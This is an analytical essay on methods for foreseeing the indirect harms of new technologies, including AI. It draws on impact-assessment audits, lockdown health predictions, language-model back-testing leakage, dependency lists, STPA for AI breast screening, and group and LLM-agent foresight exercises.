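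More recent environmental impact statements are still vague. *Scientific shortcomings in environmental impact statements internationally* (Singh, Lerner and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 68 of them from seven countries and found promises to limit damage "where feasible" or "to the extent possible". Assessors mostly relied on professional judgement to decide which impacts were significant, and explained little of their reasoning.

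At first sight, these audits suggest that assessors rarely miss an impact. Culhane's team interviewed 120 people who knew the projects and found just three unanticipated impacts. Only one was harmful, when dredging in Tacoma harbour stirred up toxic sediment. Assessors had badly understated another five impacts, including one where the Corps had flatly denied a warning from the Environmental Protection Agency that proved correct. *Dealing with uncertainty in impact assessment*, from EIANZ, a professional body in Australia and New Zealand, also says that assessors rarely overlook an impact altogether but often get its size wrong.

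That is encouraging for dams and roads, whose effects are mostly local and familiar, but it is much weaker evidence about indirect harms. An audit can count a miss only if somebody noticed the effect and connected it to the project. A highway engineer asked about the side effects of a safer road would be unlikely to mention a reduced supply of donor organs. The number of misses also varies between audits. Morrison-Saunders examined six projects in Western Australia and classed 14% of their 75 impacts as unexpected, which is ten or eleven surprises, compared with six in 28 British projects.

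The Western Australian audit also tracked what managers did about each impact. Managers responded to 28 of the 31 impacts that needed a response, and assessors had predicted 18 of those 28 inaccurately or not at all. At one dam, assessors had expected lampreys, a migrating fish, to get past the wall by crossing the land beside it. The lampreys failed, but the prediction had led managers to watch for them there, so they smoothed the wall and added a mesh to guide the fish. Later monitoring showed that the changes worked.

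Morrison-Saunders therefore thinks accuracy is the wrong focus. An assessment could predict twenty trivial impacts correctly, miss an irreversible one, and still score well. About 14% of predictions in the audit concerned impacts that safeguards had prevented, so simply counting correct predictions would have undervalued some of the most useful work. A back-test of indirect harms should at least weight each harm by its severity and record separately whether a prediction led anyone to act.

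### Forecasts of the telephone and of inventions

The telephone is a closer parallel to AI than a reservoir is, because it changed how a whole society behaved. For *Forecasting the Telephone* (1983), the political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool and his colleagues collected predictions of the telephone's social effects from 1876 to the Second World War, then asked which had been good and what methods had produced them. The better forecasts tended to come from people who considered both what the technology could do and what customers would pay for. Alexander Graham Bell, for example, described a network linking homes and businesses through central exchanges in 1878, when most telephones still came in connected pairs.

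Pool's study starts from predictions rather than surprises, as a back-test should. But there was no comparable country without telephones, so Pool had to rely on judgement to decide whether the telephone had caused a social change. Forecasts by famous inventors and company executives were also more likely to survive in print than those of people who turned out to be wrong. Predictions are easier to collect while a technology is young. Elon University and the Pew Center later did this for the internet, according to a post recommending Pool's book on ibiblio, an online archive.

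Pool also saw that scoring only a forecaster's best guess is a poor test. Etheredge recalls his example in *What Next?* (1997): three outcomes are possible, with probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. A sensible analyst predicts the third, and also predicts that this forecast will probably be wrong. Scoring only the best guess would fail that analyst 60% of the time, even though the probabilities were exactly right.

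Forecasts of inventions are easier to score than forecasts of harms, but their accuracy doesn't show how well a method anticipates harms. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of 100 innovations they considered "very likely" by the end of the century. Albright's *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002) reports that a panel of technologists and futurists later rated fewer than half of the forecasts as good and timely, a poor result for events described as very likely. About 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication met that standard, but no other field passed 50%.

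The effects of computing are not easy to foresee. Someone could have correctly predicted the mobile phone without knowing how it would affect children's sleep.

### The nearest thing to a test for indirect harms

Nobody appears to have run a formal back-test of methods for finding indirect harms. Researchers have checked narrower forecasts, such as those made by vaccine models and predictions of experimental results. The closest attempt concerns the COVID-19 lockdowns, which kept people apart, as governments intended, and so left many lonelier or poorer.

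In spring 2020, public health teams in Scotland and Wales each carried out a health impact assessment, which uses checklists of population groups and influences on health to work out whom a policy might help or hurt. The Scottish team of five finished in a week, before lockdown began, without consulting anyone outside the team. The Welsh team spent about six weeks and interviewed fifteen people with relevant knowledge. In *Predicted and observed impacts of COVID-19 lockdowns*, Green, Ashton and colleagues (2022) compared both sets of predictions with data up to December 2021. They knew of no earlier study that had compared a health impact assessment's predictions with what happened.

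Nearly all the predicted effects had occurred in the predicted direction, including lost income, disrupted schooling and more domestic abuse. But the Scottish team also warned of unrest, and no significant unrest followed. Both teams expected older people's mental health to suffer most, yet older people reported less anxiety and loneliness than young people. The Welsh team foresaw an opportunity for local tourism, but neither team foresaw the traffic, higher accommodation prices and environmental damage that came with it.

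The result is promising, but the scoring was lenient. Green and colleagues had worked on the original assessments, and they checked only the direction of each effect, not its size. In their table, they marked the Scottish warning of "potential for unrest" as confirmed, although they wrote in the text that little unrest occurred. They also marked as confirmed both a Scottish prediction that homeless people would suffer and a Welsh one that they would benefit. These could both be true, since services closed while councils found emergency accommodation, but knowing only the direction of each effect is little help in judging whether homeless people ended up better or worse off.

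Timing and causation are also problems. The Welsh team wrote after lockdown had started and based its forecast of falling crime partly on early police reports, so the forecast to some extent described the present. The effects of lockdown are also hard to separate from those of the virus, because no similar country went through the same pandemic without restrictions. Fear of infection may have kept people away from hospitals regardless of the rules.

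Even a sensible prediction needs checking. Petticrew, Cummins and colleagues (2007), in *Validating Health Impact Assessment*, looked at how a new hypermarket affected local people's diets. The effects differed from what an assessor would have predicted from previous studies.

### Language models that already know the outcome

To run the missing test, researchers could have a language model apply a foresight method to hundreds of past measures in an afternoon, but the model's training data probably includes how those cases turned out. If they ask it to list the side effects of repealing helmet laws as if it were 1995, it may mention organ donors because it was trained on the economists' papers. Telling it to ignore later knowledge doesn't solve this. According to *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), models cannot reliably distinguish knowledge that dates from before the cut-off from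 knowledge that came later.

Paleka and colleagues describe subtler leaks. Suppose that in 2025 researchers test a model by asking whether Queen Elizabeth II will live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so if the researchers already know the answer, it must be no. Similarly, researchers who ask only about measures with well-studied side effects reveal to the model that there is something to find. Questions written afterwards can also leak information by being oddly specific. One set of forecasting questions, generated from news reports, included one about whether a body would be found in a rubbish bin on a particular block in Detroit. Hardly anyone would have thought to ask that beforehand, or to ask whether repealing a helmet law would deter living kidney donors.

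Search engines can also leak later knowledge into a test. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" and restricted the results to before December 2018, the city's virology institute featured prominently, though it became famous only during the pandemic. The search engine had apparently used later knowledge to rank the old documents. A model's training data may also include events after its stated cut-off. When the researchers told one version of GPT-4o that its cut-off was later than the official date of October 2023, it gave the correct date for a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that November. It may have been guessing, since newspapers had already discussed a possible visit. The researchers suggest using the model's release date as a safer limit.

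Several papers from 2026 try to repair back-tests that leak information from after the cut-off. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* splits a model's reasoning into separate claims, dates each one, and lets only claims from before the cut-off count towards the forecast. *TEMPO* trains the model to choose evidence from the right period, on the grounds that a model doesn't need to forget later facts as long as it doesn't use them. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* estimates how much leakage has improved the score and corrects for it. If a model's average error in a back-test is 0.10, and leakage has lowered it by an estimated 0.05, the adjusted error is 0.15. The estimate has to allow for a model legitimately knowing more about some periods than others.

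These repairs work better for questions with a definite answer than for an open-ended search for harms. Doctors could have known in 1995 that riders without helmets were more likely to become organ donors, so that claim would pass a check on dates. But the model may have picked it over thousands of other facts from 1995 only because its training data included what happened later.

The surest remedy is to use outcomes that emerged after the model's release. This is difficult for indirect harms because they can take years to appear. Organ donations were still rising seven years after states repealed their helmet laws, and a language model that old would interest few people. Researchers could test archived models whose weights are public, but these would be weaker than the ones in use. Otherwise they have to record predictions now, with a channel, direction, size and probability for each, and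 wait for the outcomes. If they give the same cases to human experts and to people using a simple checklist, they will also find out whether the model predicts any better.

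## Listing who depends on the problem or on the old way of solving it

A dependency list records who or what currently relies on a problem, or on the old way of handling it. Trauma doctors treated the people who became organ donors, so they knew early on that motorcycle deaths supplied organs. The list is meant to find people with that kind of knowledge before a system is released.

Suppose a tax agency plans to give every small business an AI system that fills in tax returns. An analyst could draw up the list in five steps.

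1. Assume that the system succeeds completely, so that every return is correct. Otherwise the discussion tends to drift back to what happens when the software makes mistakes.
2. Trace what the problem or the old process now supplies. It helps to go through materials, income, information, practice and signals of quality in turn. Faulty tax returns supply no materials, but bookkeepers earn money by correcting them. When thousands of owners make the same mistake, officials learn that a rule is confusing. Trainee accountants practise on simple returns. Inspectors take a tidy return as a sign of careful bookkeeping, which it no longer is once software tidies everyone's.
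3. Name who receives each item, precisely enough that someone could telephone them. "First-year trainees at small accountancy firms" is better than "the accountancy profession".
4. Ask people in those trades what they get from the present arrangement and what they would do if it stopped next Monday.
5. Ask what happened when the same problem shrank before. Tax software that caught arithmetic errors, for example, must have taken some work away from bookkeepers, and older ones will remember what they did next.

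The interviews are better for finding a channel than for estimating its size, as the trauma doctors' overestimates illustrate. People who hope to stop the change may also exaggerate how much they would lose. The analyst should therefore record who suggested each entry. The analyst should also record whether the recipient could get the same thing elsewhere, since a dependency that is easy to replace may cause no harm when it ends.

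### Causal loop diagrams

A causal loop diagram shows how people's responses feed back on one another, which a list doesn't. The technique comes from system dynamics, a field that the engineer Jay Forrester founded at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the 1950s. The analyst writes down quantities that can rise or fall and draws an arrow from each cause to its effect. A plus sign on an arrow means the two quantities move in the same direction, other things being equal, and a minus sign means they move in opposite directions. Two short strokes across an arrow mark a long delay.

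If the arrows form a closed loop, the analyst counts the minus signs. An odd number makes a balancing loop, which resists change. For example:

shortage of kidneys → (+) offers from living donors → (+) transplants → (−) shortage of kidneys

In this loop, a shortage leads more friends and relatives to offer a kidney, which eases the shortage (the loop's one minus sign). The repeal of helmet laws set off the same loop in reverse, as more kidneys came from crash victims and fewer friends and relatives offered one. Recording only that kidney patients depend on crash victims would therefore have overstated what those patients stood to lose.

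An even number of minus signs, or none, makes a reinforcing loop, in which a change feeds on itself:

reliance on AI → (−) scans read unaided → (+) unaided skill → (−) reliance on AI

Radiologists who rely on AI may read fewer scans by themselves, lose some skill, and so rely on it more. Each of these steps is a claim that someone has to check.

The diagrams don't show how large each effect is, so a reader can't tell whether living donors replace one lost kidney in ten or all of them. Arrows based on guesses look the same as arrows based on measurements unless the analyst draws them differently, for example with dotted lines. The diagrams also leave out any quantity that nobody thought to include.

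### System-Theoretic Process Analysis

Safety engineers have a more formal method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), developed by Nancy Leveson of MIT. Older methods mostly look for parts that might break, but STPA also covers accidents in which every part works. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives an example from the car ferries of Washington State. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with the engine off. The ferries' motion triggered the devices, and nobody could drive off until enough tow trucks arrived.

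The ferry case is closer to a wrong goal than to an indirect harm, because the company wanted to stop thieves and its rule also affected ferry passengers. Several of the handbook's other examples also involve flawed requirements. But an analyst can use STPA for indirect harms by including them in the analysis from the start. AI-supported breast screening can illustrate the method's four steps.

The analyst first lists losses and hazards. A loss occurs when stakeholders lose something they value, which need not be physical. *E-LENS* (2025), which applies STPA to AI ethics, includes loss of fairness and reputation. A hazard is a state of the system that would lead to a loss in the worst conditions. For breast screening, a loss might be "too few radiologists can read mammograms without AI", and the hazard might be "trainees qualify with too little unaided practice".

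The next step is to draw a diagram of who controls what, with commands pointing down and feedback pointing up. The screening programme's managers decide how many people read each mammogram, and the radiologists decide which women to call back for more tests. Drawing the diagram can itself expose a gap. For example, the managers may receive monthly figures on cancers found but nothing on how well radiologists read without AI.

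The third step is to look for unsafe control actions, which are commands that lead to a hazard in a particular context. For each command, the analyst asks what would happen if someone

- didn't give it,
- gave it,
- gave it too early, too late or in the wrong order, or
- stopped it too soon or continued it too long.

Assigning a mammogram to only one reader looks safe, and it may well be safe for the woman concerned. But it leads to the hazard when managers assign nearly all mammograms to only one reader each while trainees still need practice as second readers. It might also do so if managers continue single reading for ten years without testing anyone's unaided skill.

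Finally, the analyst writes scenarios that explain why someone would take the unsafe action. Perhaps the managers believe that trainees practise elsewhere and receive no report showing otherwise. In that case, one remedy would be an annual count of each trainee's unaided readings.

According to Leveson and Thomas, in comparisons STPA has found everything older methods found, and more. In some cases there had been an accident that the analysts didn't know about, and only STPA identified its cause. Those cases all ended in accidents, so we can learn little from them about false alarms. STPA probably raises many, since it assumes the worst conditions by design and gives no probabilities.

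For indirect harms, it is harder to decide where to draw the system's boundary. Leveson and Thomas recommend including the parts that designers have some control over. Losses may fall outside that boundary, but somebody has to think of them in the first step. In *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems*, Hagiwara, Fitch and Trapp (2026) identified 12 unsafe control actions and 22 loss scenarios. Their four losses were harm to patients, delayed or wrong treatment, inaccurate diagnoses, and clinicians' loss of trust in the system. They chose to study how a clinician and an AI system interact, so their analysis was unlikely to consider the clinician's future trainees.

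The choice of whom to consult can also narrow the analysis. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) based its STPA of a clinical AI system on published articles and input from two experts who had helped to build the system. People who build a system may not know who relied on whatever it replaced.

*Anticipation Is More Than Prediction* (Katzman, Dillahunt and Green, 2025) recommends widening both the boundary and the group of people consulted. In its hypothetical example, the US Department of Veterans Affairs offers a chatbot to veterans waiting to see a counsellor. An analysis with a wider boundary would consider that fewer veterans might take part in human counselling, or that managers might cite heavy chatbot use to justify cutting human counselling. Making a dependency list is an easy way to do this widening before an STPA begins.

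### A dependency list for AI-supported breast screening

In standard European breast screening, two people read each mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this double reading or to reading with AI support. The AI system gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists read it. It also marked suspicious areas for them.

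Screening with AI found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it. Both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer. Cancers diagnosed between screening rounds were 12% less common with AI. That difference could be due to chance, but the trial was large enough to show that an increase of 20% or more is unlikely.

Radiologists' reading workload also fell by 44.3% in interim results from the first 80,033 women, according to Sánchez (2026) in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* notes that about 90% of the mammograms went to a single reader. That accounts for nearly all of the saving, because reading 90 women's mammograms once and 10 women's twice takes 110 readings instead of 200. Many Swedish regions have begun to adopt the method, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast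 cancer screening*.

The table lists what the second human reading may have provided besides a second opinion on the patient. Each entry is a hypothesis unless someone has observed the harm.

| What double reading supplies | Who receives it | Possible harm if it shrinks | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice alongside an experienced partner | Newly qualified readers | Weaker training | Hypothesis |
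| Thousands of readings a year | All readers | Lower accuracy | Hypothesis |
| Frequent sight of normal mammograms | All readers | Poorer judgement of what is normal | Hypothesis |
| Two opinions to compare | Managers who check quality | Weak readers go unnoticed | Hypothesis |
| A human standard of comparison | Researchers who test new AI versions | A worse version is harder to detect | Hypothesis |
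| Skilled posts | Radiographers who read mammograms | Fewer careers | Hypothesis |
| A manageable number of disagreements | Readers who settle them | More disputed cases | Observed in an English study, with AI used differently |

The training entry has some support. De Vries, Staff and colleagues (2023), in *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*, examined 83,265 sets of mammograms from north-east Scotland, where the second reader could see the first reader's opinion. Second readers agreed with the first more often when the first was more experienced. The researchers suggest that newly qualified readers could start as second readers to learn, but they didn't test whether anyone learned this way.

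Who is affected depends on which mammogram reader the AI replaces. *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms* reports that in Denmark the most experienced radiologists usually read second, and that the health authorities have recommended replacing first readers if the evidence supports it. This would remove the position that less experienced radiologists usually hold.

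There are two reasons to doubt the training entry. Single reading is normal in the United States, so radiologists there learn without a second reader. AI could also do some of the teaching. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, a study of trainee radiologists, suggests that comparing their own judgement with the AI's may help trainees learn, but that passively accepting its answers may encourage overreliance.

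*A survey by the European Society of Breast Imaging on radiologists' preferences* reports that a European guideline group suggests 3,500 to 11,000 readings a year for each reader. If a programme shared a 44% cut equally, someone who now reads 6,000 mammograms a year would read 3,360 and fall below that range. Someone who reads 12,000 would drop to 6,720, which might help, since a Norwegian study found that readers missed more cancers above 10,000 a year. A programme could instead cut jobs and keep the remaining readers' workloads the same, so that they get as much practice as before. It isn't clear that volume matters much. According to *A machine learning model based on readers' characteristics to predict their performances*, many studies found no link between the number of readings and the share of cancers found, while others found that more reading helped.

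*Challenges in Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Breast Cancer Screening Programs*, a systematic review, cites warnings that radiologists could lose skill if AI took over reading normal mammograms. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* raises the same concern about chest X-rays and proposes giving trainees a selection of normal images. In the Swedish trial, however, a radiologist still read every mammogram, so the concern applies more to a future system that clears normal scans by itself. Still, a study of endoscopists suggests that skills can also fade when people work alongside AI.

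Double reading provides information about quality. *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers* could compare two readers' decisions on 401,682 women in England because both had read every case. In the Scottish data, agreement between pairs of readers ranged from 0.21 to 0.96, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. But pairs who agreed less did not find significantly fewer or more cancers, so disagreement may be a poor sign of weak reading. Managers could also compare each reader with the AI.

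The harm to careers depends on the country. England has trained radiographers, who traditionally take the images, to read mammograms since the 1990s, according to RSNA's *Trained Radiographers May Be a Solution for the Radiologist Shortage*. They could lose work if readings fell by nearly half. But the UK has 30% fewer radiologists than it needs, so for some years the drop in readings might only offset this shortage.

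That shortage figure comes from *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026), which also provides the only direct evidence of a harm on the list. The researchers worked with Google, which made the AI system. They took past mammograms of 50,000 women from two English screening centres and replaced the second reader with AI. The number of human readings halved, but more cases went to arbitration, in which further readers settle the decision. Arbitrations rose by 142% at the centre that sent only disagreements, and by 22% at the one that sent every case either reader wanted to recall. The researchers estimate that total reading time still fell by 40%. The Swedish programme uses AI differently, so its arbitrators may see no such increase.

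The same study illustrates the need for a human standard. Warren and colleagues judged the AI against decisions that two human readers had made years earlier. If most women have only one reader, who has already seen the AI's marks, future researchers will have fewer such decisions to judge AI against.

The final step is to check what happened in earlier cases where radiologists had fewer mammograms to read. In Denmark's national screening programme, the reading workload fell by 33.5% after it introduced AI, while cancers found rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per thousand women screened. Those figures are reassuring for patients, but they don't cover training or how well radiologists read without help. An analyst could ask Danish trainees how many mammograms they now read without help, and ask American radiologists how they learned to read them.

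Even a thorough dependency list would probably omit overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused trouble. The Swedish trial found more cancers with AI, 6.4 per thousand women compared with 5.0, but Sánchez notes that it did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer. Some of the additional women diagnosed may have had treatment they didn't need. Because this harm would come from what the AI adds rather than what it takes away, the list would include it only if someone thought of the women whose harmless tumours the old readers had missed.

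### When to stop tracing

Each entry on a dependency list can lead to another. Radiologists who read fewer scans may lose skill from lack of practice, and then miss more cancers when the software fails. In *Speculation for RE*, an article on anticipating the effects of software, Darby, Sawyer and Bencomo point out that links between causes and consequences become less certain further into the future. They note that people who map consequences in rounds often stop after a fixed number of rounds.

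A fixed limit on how many links to trace is easy to follow, but it can miss real effects. An analyst who always stopped after two links would have seen that helmet laws lead to fewer brain deaths and therefore fewer deceased donors, but would have missed how living donors responded two links later.

The strength of the links matters more than their number. If each link has an 80% chance of holding once the one before it has held, a four-link chain has a 41% chance of holding (0.8⁴). At 50% per link, the chance is 6%. These probabilities are usually rough guesses, but writing them down makes it harder to treat a long chain as likely just because each step sounds reasonable.

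A practical rule is to add a link only if the analyst can name who it would affect, someone who would know about it, and a record that would look different if it were real. "Trainees get less practice" passes, because the analyst can ask trainees and count their readings. "Fewer medical students choose radiology" is much weaker, because students might avoid a shrinking field or might like it better with less routine work. When well-informed people disagree about even the direction of an effect, another link adds only a guess, so the analyst should note the open question and stop. But a possible harm that would be very severe or irreversible may be worth following one link further, if the entry is clearly marked as a guess.

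The analyst also has to decide when to stop interviewing. If three radiologists in a row add nothing new, a fourth probably won't either, but a radiographer or a trainee still might. It makes sense to interview people in other roles before stopping.

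## Group exercises and language models that generate candidate harms

A dependency list can easily miss harms that come from what a system adds, such as overdiagnosis. Participants in group exercises start from the system and consider what its success might lead to. Diefenbach, Stoll and Ullrich found 40 methods that can reveal negative consequences of new technology in *Critical Foresight of Human-Computer Interaction*. Well-known exercises include futures wheels, Delphi panels, premortems and scenario writing, and language models can now carry out versions of some of these in minutes. Somebody still has to check the candidate harms that all these methods produce.

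### What researchers do without a method

*That's important, but* (Do, Pang and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 20 computer scientists at ten North American universities about the unintended consequences of their research. All 20 thought such consequences were important to consider, and 18 remembered a project of their own that had led to some, but none looked for them in advance as a regular part of their work. They thought about consequences when a grant application or a conference required a statement, or after something had already happened. One researcher changed topics after reading Reddit comments about a video of the project.

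Some of the researchers relied on their university's ethics board, but these boards protect a study's participants, and American rules don't allow them to review the study's effects on society. Others relied on each other. According to *The Case for Anticipating Undesirable Consequences of Computing Innovations* (2023), some professors depend on students who have taken more ethics courses, while students depend on their professors' experience.

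Good intentions also made people less likely to look for harms. One researcher, whose work aimed to reduce an existing problem, said "it doesn't make sense for me to worry about the negative consequences". But indirect harms come from solving the problem, rather than from misuse or bad design, so people with a worthy goal have as much reason to look for them as anyone else.

In 2020 NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, required every paper to include a statement of its possible effects on society, good and bad. *AI Ethics Statements* (2021) collected all 1,898 statements, and *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) analysed 300 of them. About 30% mentioned efficiency, 24% bias, 19% privacy and 10% the environment, but only 6% mentioned jobs or working life. These figures include benefits as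 well as harms.

When authors did discuss harm, they often described a malicious person misusing the method, or a system making errors. Some treated efficiency as good in itself and didn't discuss its consequences. Others predicted that more efficient computation would save energy, which leaves open whether people would then do more computing, just as people drive more when their cars use less fuel.

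A few authors did describe indirect harms. One team wrote an algorithm to plan community health workers' visits and warned that it might encourage health services to replace some of those workers with automated calls and texts. So even a short statement can identify an indirect harm if its authors assume that their method works. Nanayakkara and colleagues cite a survey of 50 researchers, most of whom spent less than two hours on their statement. NeurIPS has since replaced the statements with a checklist.

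### Four exercises and what they cost

Suppose a hospital plans to give its doctors an AI interpreter that translates every conversation perfectly. To make a futures wheel, a few people write "perfect AI interpreter" in the middle of a sheet of paper, ask what would happen next, and write their answers in a ring around the phrase. They might write that patients no longer wait for an interpreter, the hospital books fewer human interpreters, and relatives stop coming along to translate.

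The group then asks the same question about each answer. Relatives who stay at home don't hear how to give the patient's medicines. Interpreters lose a steady income, and some leave the profession. In the third round, somebody realises that the local courts hire the same interpreters and may no longer find one at short notice. According to Fröhling and colleagues, three rounds are usually enough, and facilitators often use the last one to ask what the consequences mean for the original subject.

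A group can make a futures wheel in an afternoon with only paper and pens, and no special training. The exercise is good for finding harms several steps away, like the one in the courts. But if the group writes five answers to every question, three rounds produce 155 entries (5 + 25 + 125), more than anyone will investigate. Confident speakers can also steer the group, so it helps if everyone writes down a few answers before anyone speaks.

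A Delphi panel avoids that problem because the experts never meet. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed the method in the 1950s. A facilitator sends the same questions to each expert, collects the answers, and returns an anonymous summary with the reasons people gave. The experts can then change their answers, and the facilitator repeats the process until the answers stop changing much. For the hospital, one question might be how many court interpreters will still be working in the region in five years.

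Delphi panels are better for judging a list of harms than for creating one, although the first round can invite suggestions. They take weeks, and *Blip* (Pang, Santy and colleagues, 2024) points out that methods that depend on experts are hard to use often or on a large scale. Agreement can also be misleading. On a panel about helmet laws with nine transport economists and one trauma doctor, the doctor's warning about organ donors would be an outlier. The facilitator should therefore pass on unusual answers and the reasons for them, as well as the average.

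A premortem is much quicker and can take less than an hour. The psychologist Gary Klein popularised the exercise, in which the members of a project team imagine that their project has failed and each write down why. This makes it easier to voice doubts, because everyone has to explain the failure and so nobody looks disloyal.

To find indirect harms, the team should imagine that the AI interpreter has translated perfectly for three years and that the hospital has just withdrawn it anyway. If they start from the usual premise, that the interpreter failed, they will mostly write about mistranslations. The team can still only draw on what its members know, so it is worth inviting a human interpreter or a court clerk.

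In scenario writing, people who might be affected by a technology write short stories about life with it a few years from now. A patient's daughter might describe finding three new boxes of pills one evening, with no one to explain them. Such stories include everyday details that specialists tend to leave out. However, it takes time to collect the stories, read them and identify the harms they describe. A vivid story can also make an unlikely harm seem likely.

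A language model can write such stories more cheaply, but it may keep returning to the same few harms. In *Simulating Policy Impacts* (2024), Barnett, Kieslich and Diakopoulos started with 50 effects of generative AI on news and media, grouped into ten themes, which earlier researchers had found in stories written by people. When they gave GPT-4 only a theme and asked for ten stories, the stories covered all of the theme's effects in just one case out of ten. Nine of the ten stories about well-being included mental harm, and none included physical harm. The researchers avoided this problem by giving GPT-4 each of the 50 effects by name, which they could do only because people had already written stories containing them. Newer models may produce more variety.

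Running an exercise with two separate groups gives a rough idea of how many harms both have missed. Suppose the hospital's doctors list 30 plausible harms, a group of interpreters lists 20, and 12 harms are on both lists. The interpreters found 40% of the doctors' harms. If they also found 40% of all the plausible harms, there are about 50 in total (20 ÷ 0.4), and the two lists together contain 38 of them. The true total is probably higher, because both groups will have found the obvious harms.

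### Simulated agents against people

Fröhling and colleagues had language models make futures wheels for four uses of AI:

- a companion chatbot,
- a soft toy that answers children's questions about science,
- a "griefbot" that imitates a dead relative, and
- an app that matches people who want to die with providers of assisted dying.

Companion chatbots are already in wide use, while the app is only an idea.

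Six simulated participants, or agents, worked on each wheel. They all ran on the same model, GPT-4.1 mini, but each had a different attitude to AI, from "alarmed" to "enthusiastic". In a pilot without these attitudes, more than 90% of the final consequences were harmful. The agents worked separately through three rounds and sorted the consequences they generated into risks and benefits. Another model then removed duplicates.

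The researchers ran the exercise 30 times for each use. The average number of consequences per run ranged from 86 for the toy to 110 for the griefbot. Sorting these and removing duplicates left 27 distinct risks for the toy and 47 for the griefbot. After about 20 runs, further runs added little new.

For comparison, 42 experts and 42 laypeople did the exercise alone on a website, and 36 of the 84 could ask an AI for suggestions. A panel of 170 experts then rated risks the agents had proposed, and another 120 experts rated risks the people had proposed. Among other things, they judged whether each risk was systemic, meaning it could spread widely through society.

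| | Agents | People without AI help | People with AI help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of risks for each use | 25–32 | 7–20 | 13–33 |
| Share that experts judged systemic | 84–100% | 12–100% | 24–63% |

Experts judged 103 of the agents' 110 risks to be systemic. People matched that share only once, when experts without AI help listed seven risks for the assisted-dying app and all seven were judged systemic. With AI help, people listed about as many risks as the agents, but fewer of them were systemic. Raters thought the people's risks were more likely and more severe, but not very original. Most scored between 1 and 2.3 out of 5 for novelty and originality, while the agents' average scores were closer to 3.

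The researchers also interviewed seven specialists, who judged about three-quarters of the risks listed by the agents to be systemic. The specialists found the list broad and liked not having to start from a blank page. They rejected some risks, such as data breaches, because these applied to any AI system, and others because the link between the technology and the harm was too weak. One specialist, for example, doubted that griefbots could cause a collapse of social cohesion.

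The specialists added 19 risks of their own. One specialist asked what would happen if a child told the toy that someone was hurting them, and whether the school or the police would find out. This is a lost by-product, since a child who confides in a toy may no longer tell a teacher. It could happen even if the toy did everything its makers wanted. Specialists also mentioned electronic waste, whereas the agents' lists contained no environmental harms.

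The agents clearly produced more material, but the comparison is biased in their favor. Their instructions for the third round included a definition of systemic consequences, and the raters used a similar one, so a high score partly means that the agents followed instructions. Also, only the seven specialists rated risks from both sets. The other experts rated just one, and one panel may have been stricter than the other.

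The list of 21 risks for the companion chatbot also overstates how many are distinct. Three of them are that the population's mental health will deteriorate, that a widespread decline in mental health will burden health services, and that mental health emergencies will rise. An analyst would investigate these together. Other risks, such as the exposure of confidential information, come from failures and are not indirect harms. But the list also includes clinicians losing experience as people turn to chatbots, and families and friends supporting each other less, both of which could result from a chatbot that works very well.

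Fröhling and colleagues suggest using agents to generate a wide range of harms and people to judge them. They also warn that suggestions from AI can narrow what people think of for themselves. A group can reduce this risk by writing its own list before it sees the agents' list. It should also record which person or agent suggested each harm, so that it can judge later whether the agents were worth including.

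### Tools that use past incidents or invented stories

Other tools give people examples to react to. *Farsight* (2024), an early one for developers, showed them the reports of past incidents that most closely matched the instructions they were writing for an AI system, and suggested who might be harmed. In its test, 42 participants listed 895 different possible harms from AI features such as an email summariser, some on their own and some by choosing from the tool's suggestions.

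Pang and colleagues built Blip, which collected about 5,700 summaries of undesirable consequences from technology magazines and other online articles. In one study, nine researchers listed consequences from memory and from an online search, then used Blip to add seven more on average. In another, six researchers each found several consequences relevant to their own projects, usually in less than 15 minutes. These results suggest that examples help people think of more harms, but 15 participants are too few to show much about how the tool would work elsewhere.

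A newer tool, *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026), is meant to choose better examples. It draws on 2,034 AI incidents and 10,443 products, each of which GPT-4o described by eight features, such as its technology, industry and users. For a new product, the tool looks for incidents with matching features and similar descriptions, then shows the top five. A language model adds scenarios of how something similar might happen with that product. For an email marketing tool, RiskLens found a case in which researchers used ChatGPT to write convincing phishing emails. A simpler search that compared only descriptions returned a case in which Amazon's Alexa proposed a dangerous physical challenge.

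GPT-4o preferred the new tool's suggestion to the simpler search's in 212 of 246 comparisons (86%). However, the researchers had trained the tool on GPT-4o's relevance ratings, so the tool's suggestions reflected standards much like GPT-4o's own. One of the researchers independently judged 50 of the pairs and agreed with GPT-4o on 86% of them, which is some reassurance. In a separate study, 21 users rated their plans for assessing risk more highly after using the tool. That study had no comparison group, and spending an hour or more thinking about risk might have improved their plans anyway.

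All these tools are weak at finding indirect harms because incident reports mostly describe something going wrong. A hospital's shortage of donor organs caused by safer roads probably wouldn't appear in a database of AI incidents. Magazine articles cover a wider range of cases, since journalists also write about popular products that work as intended. But journalists can report a side effect only after somebody has noticed it.

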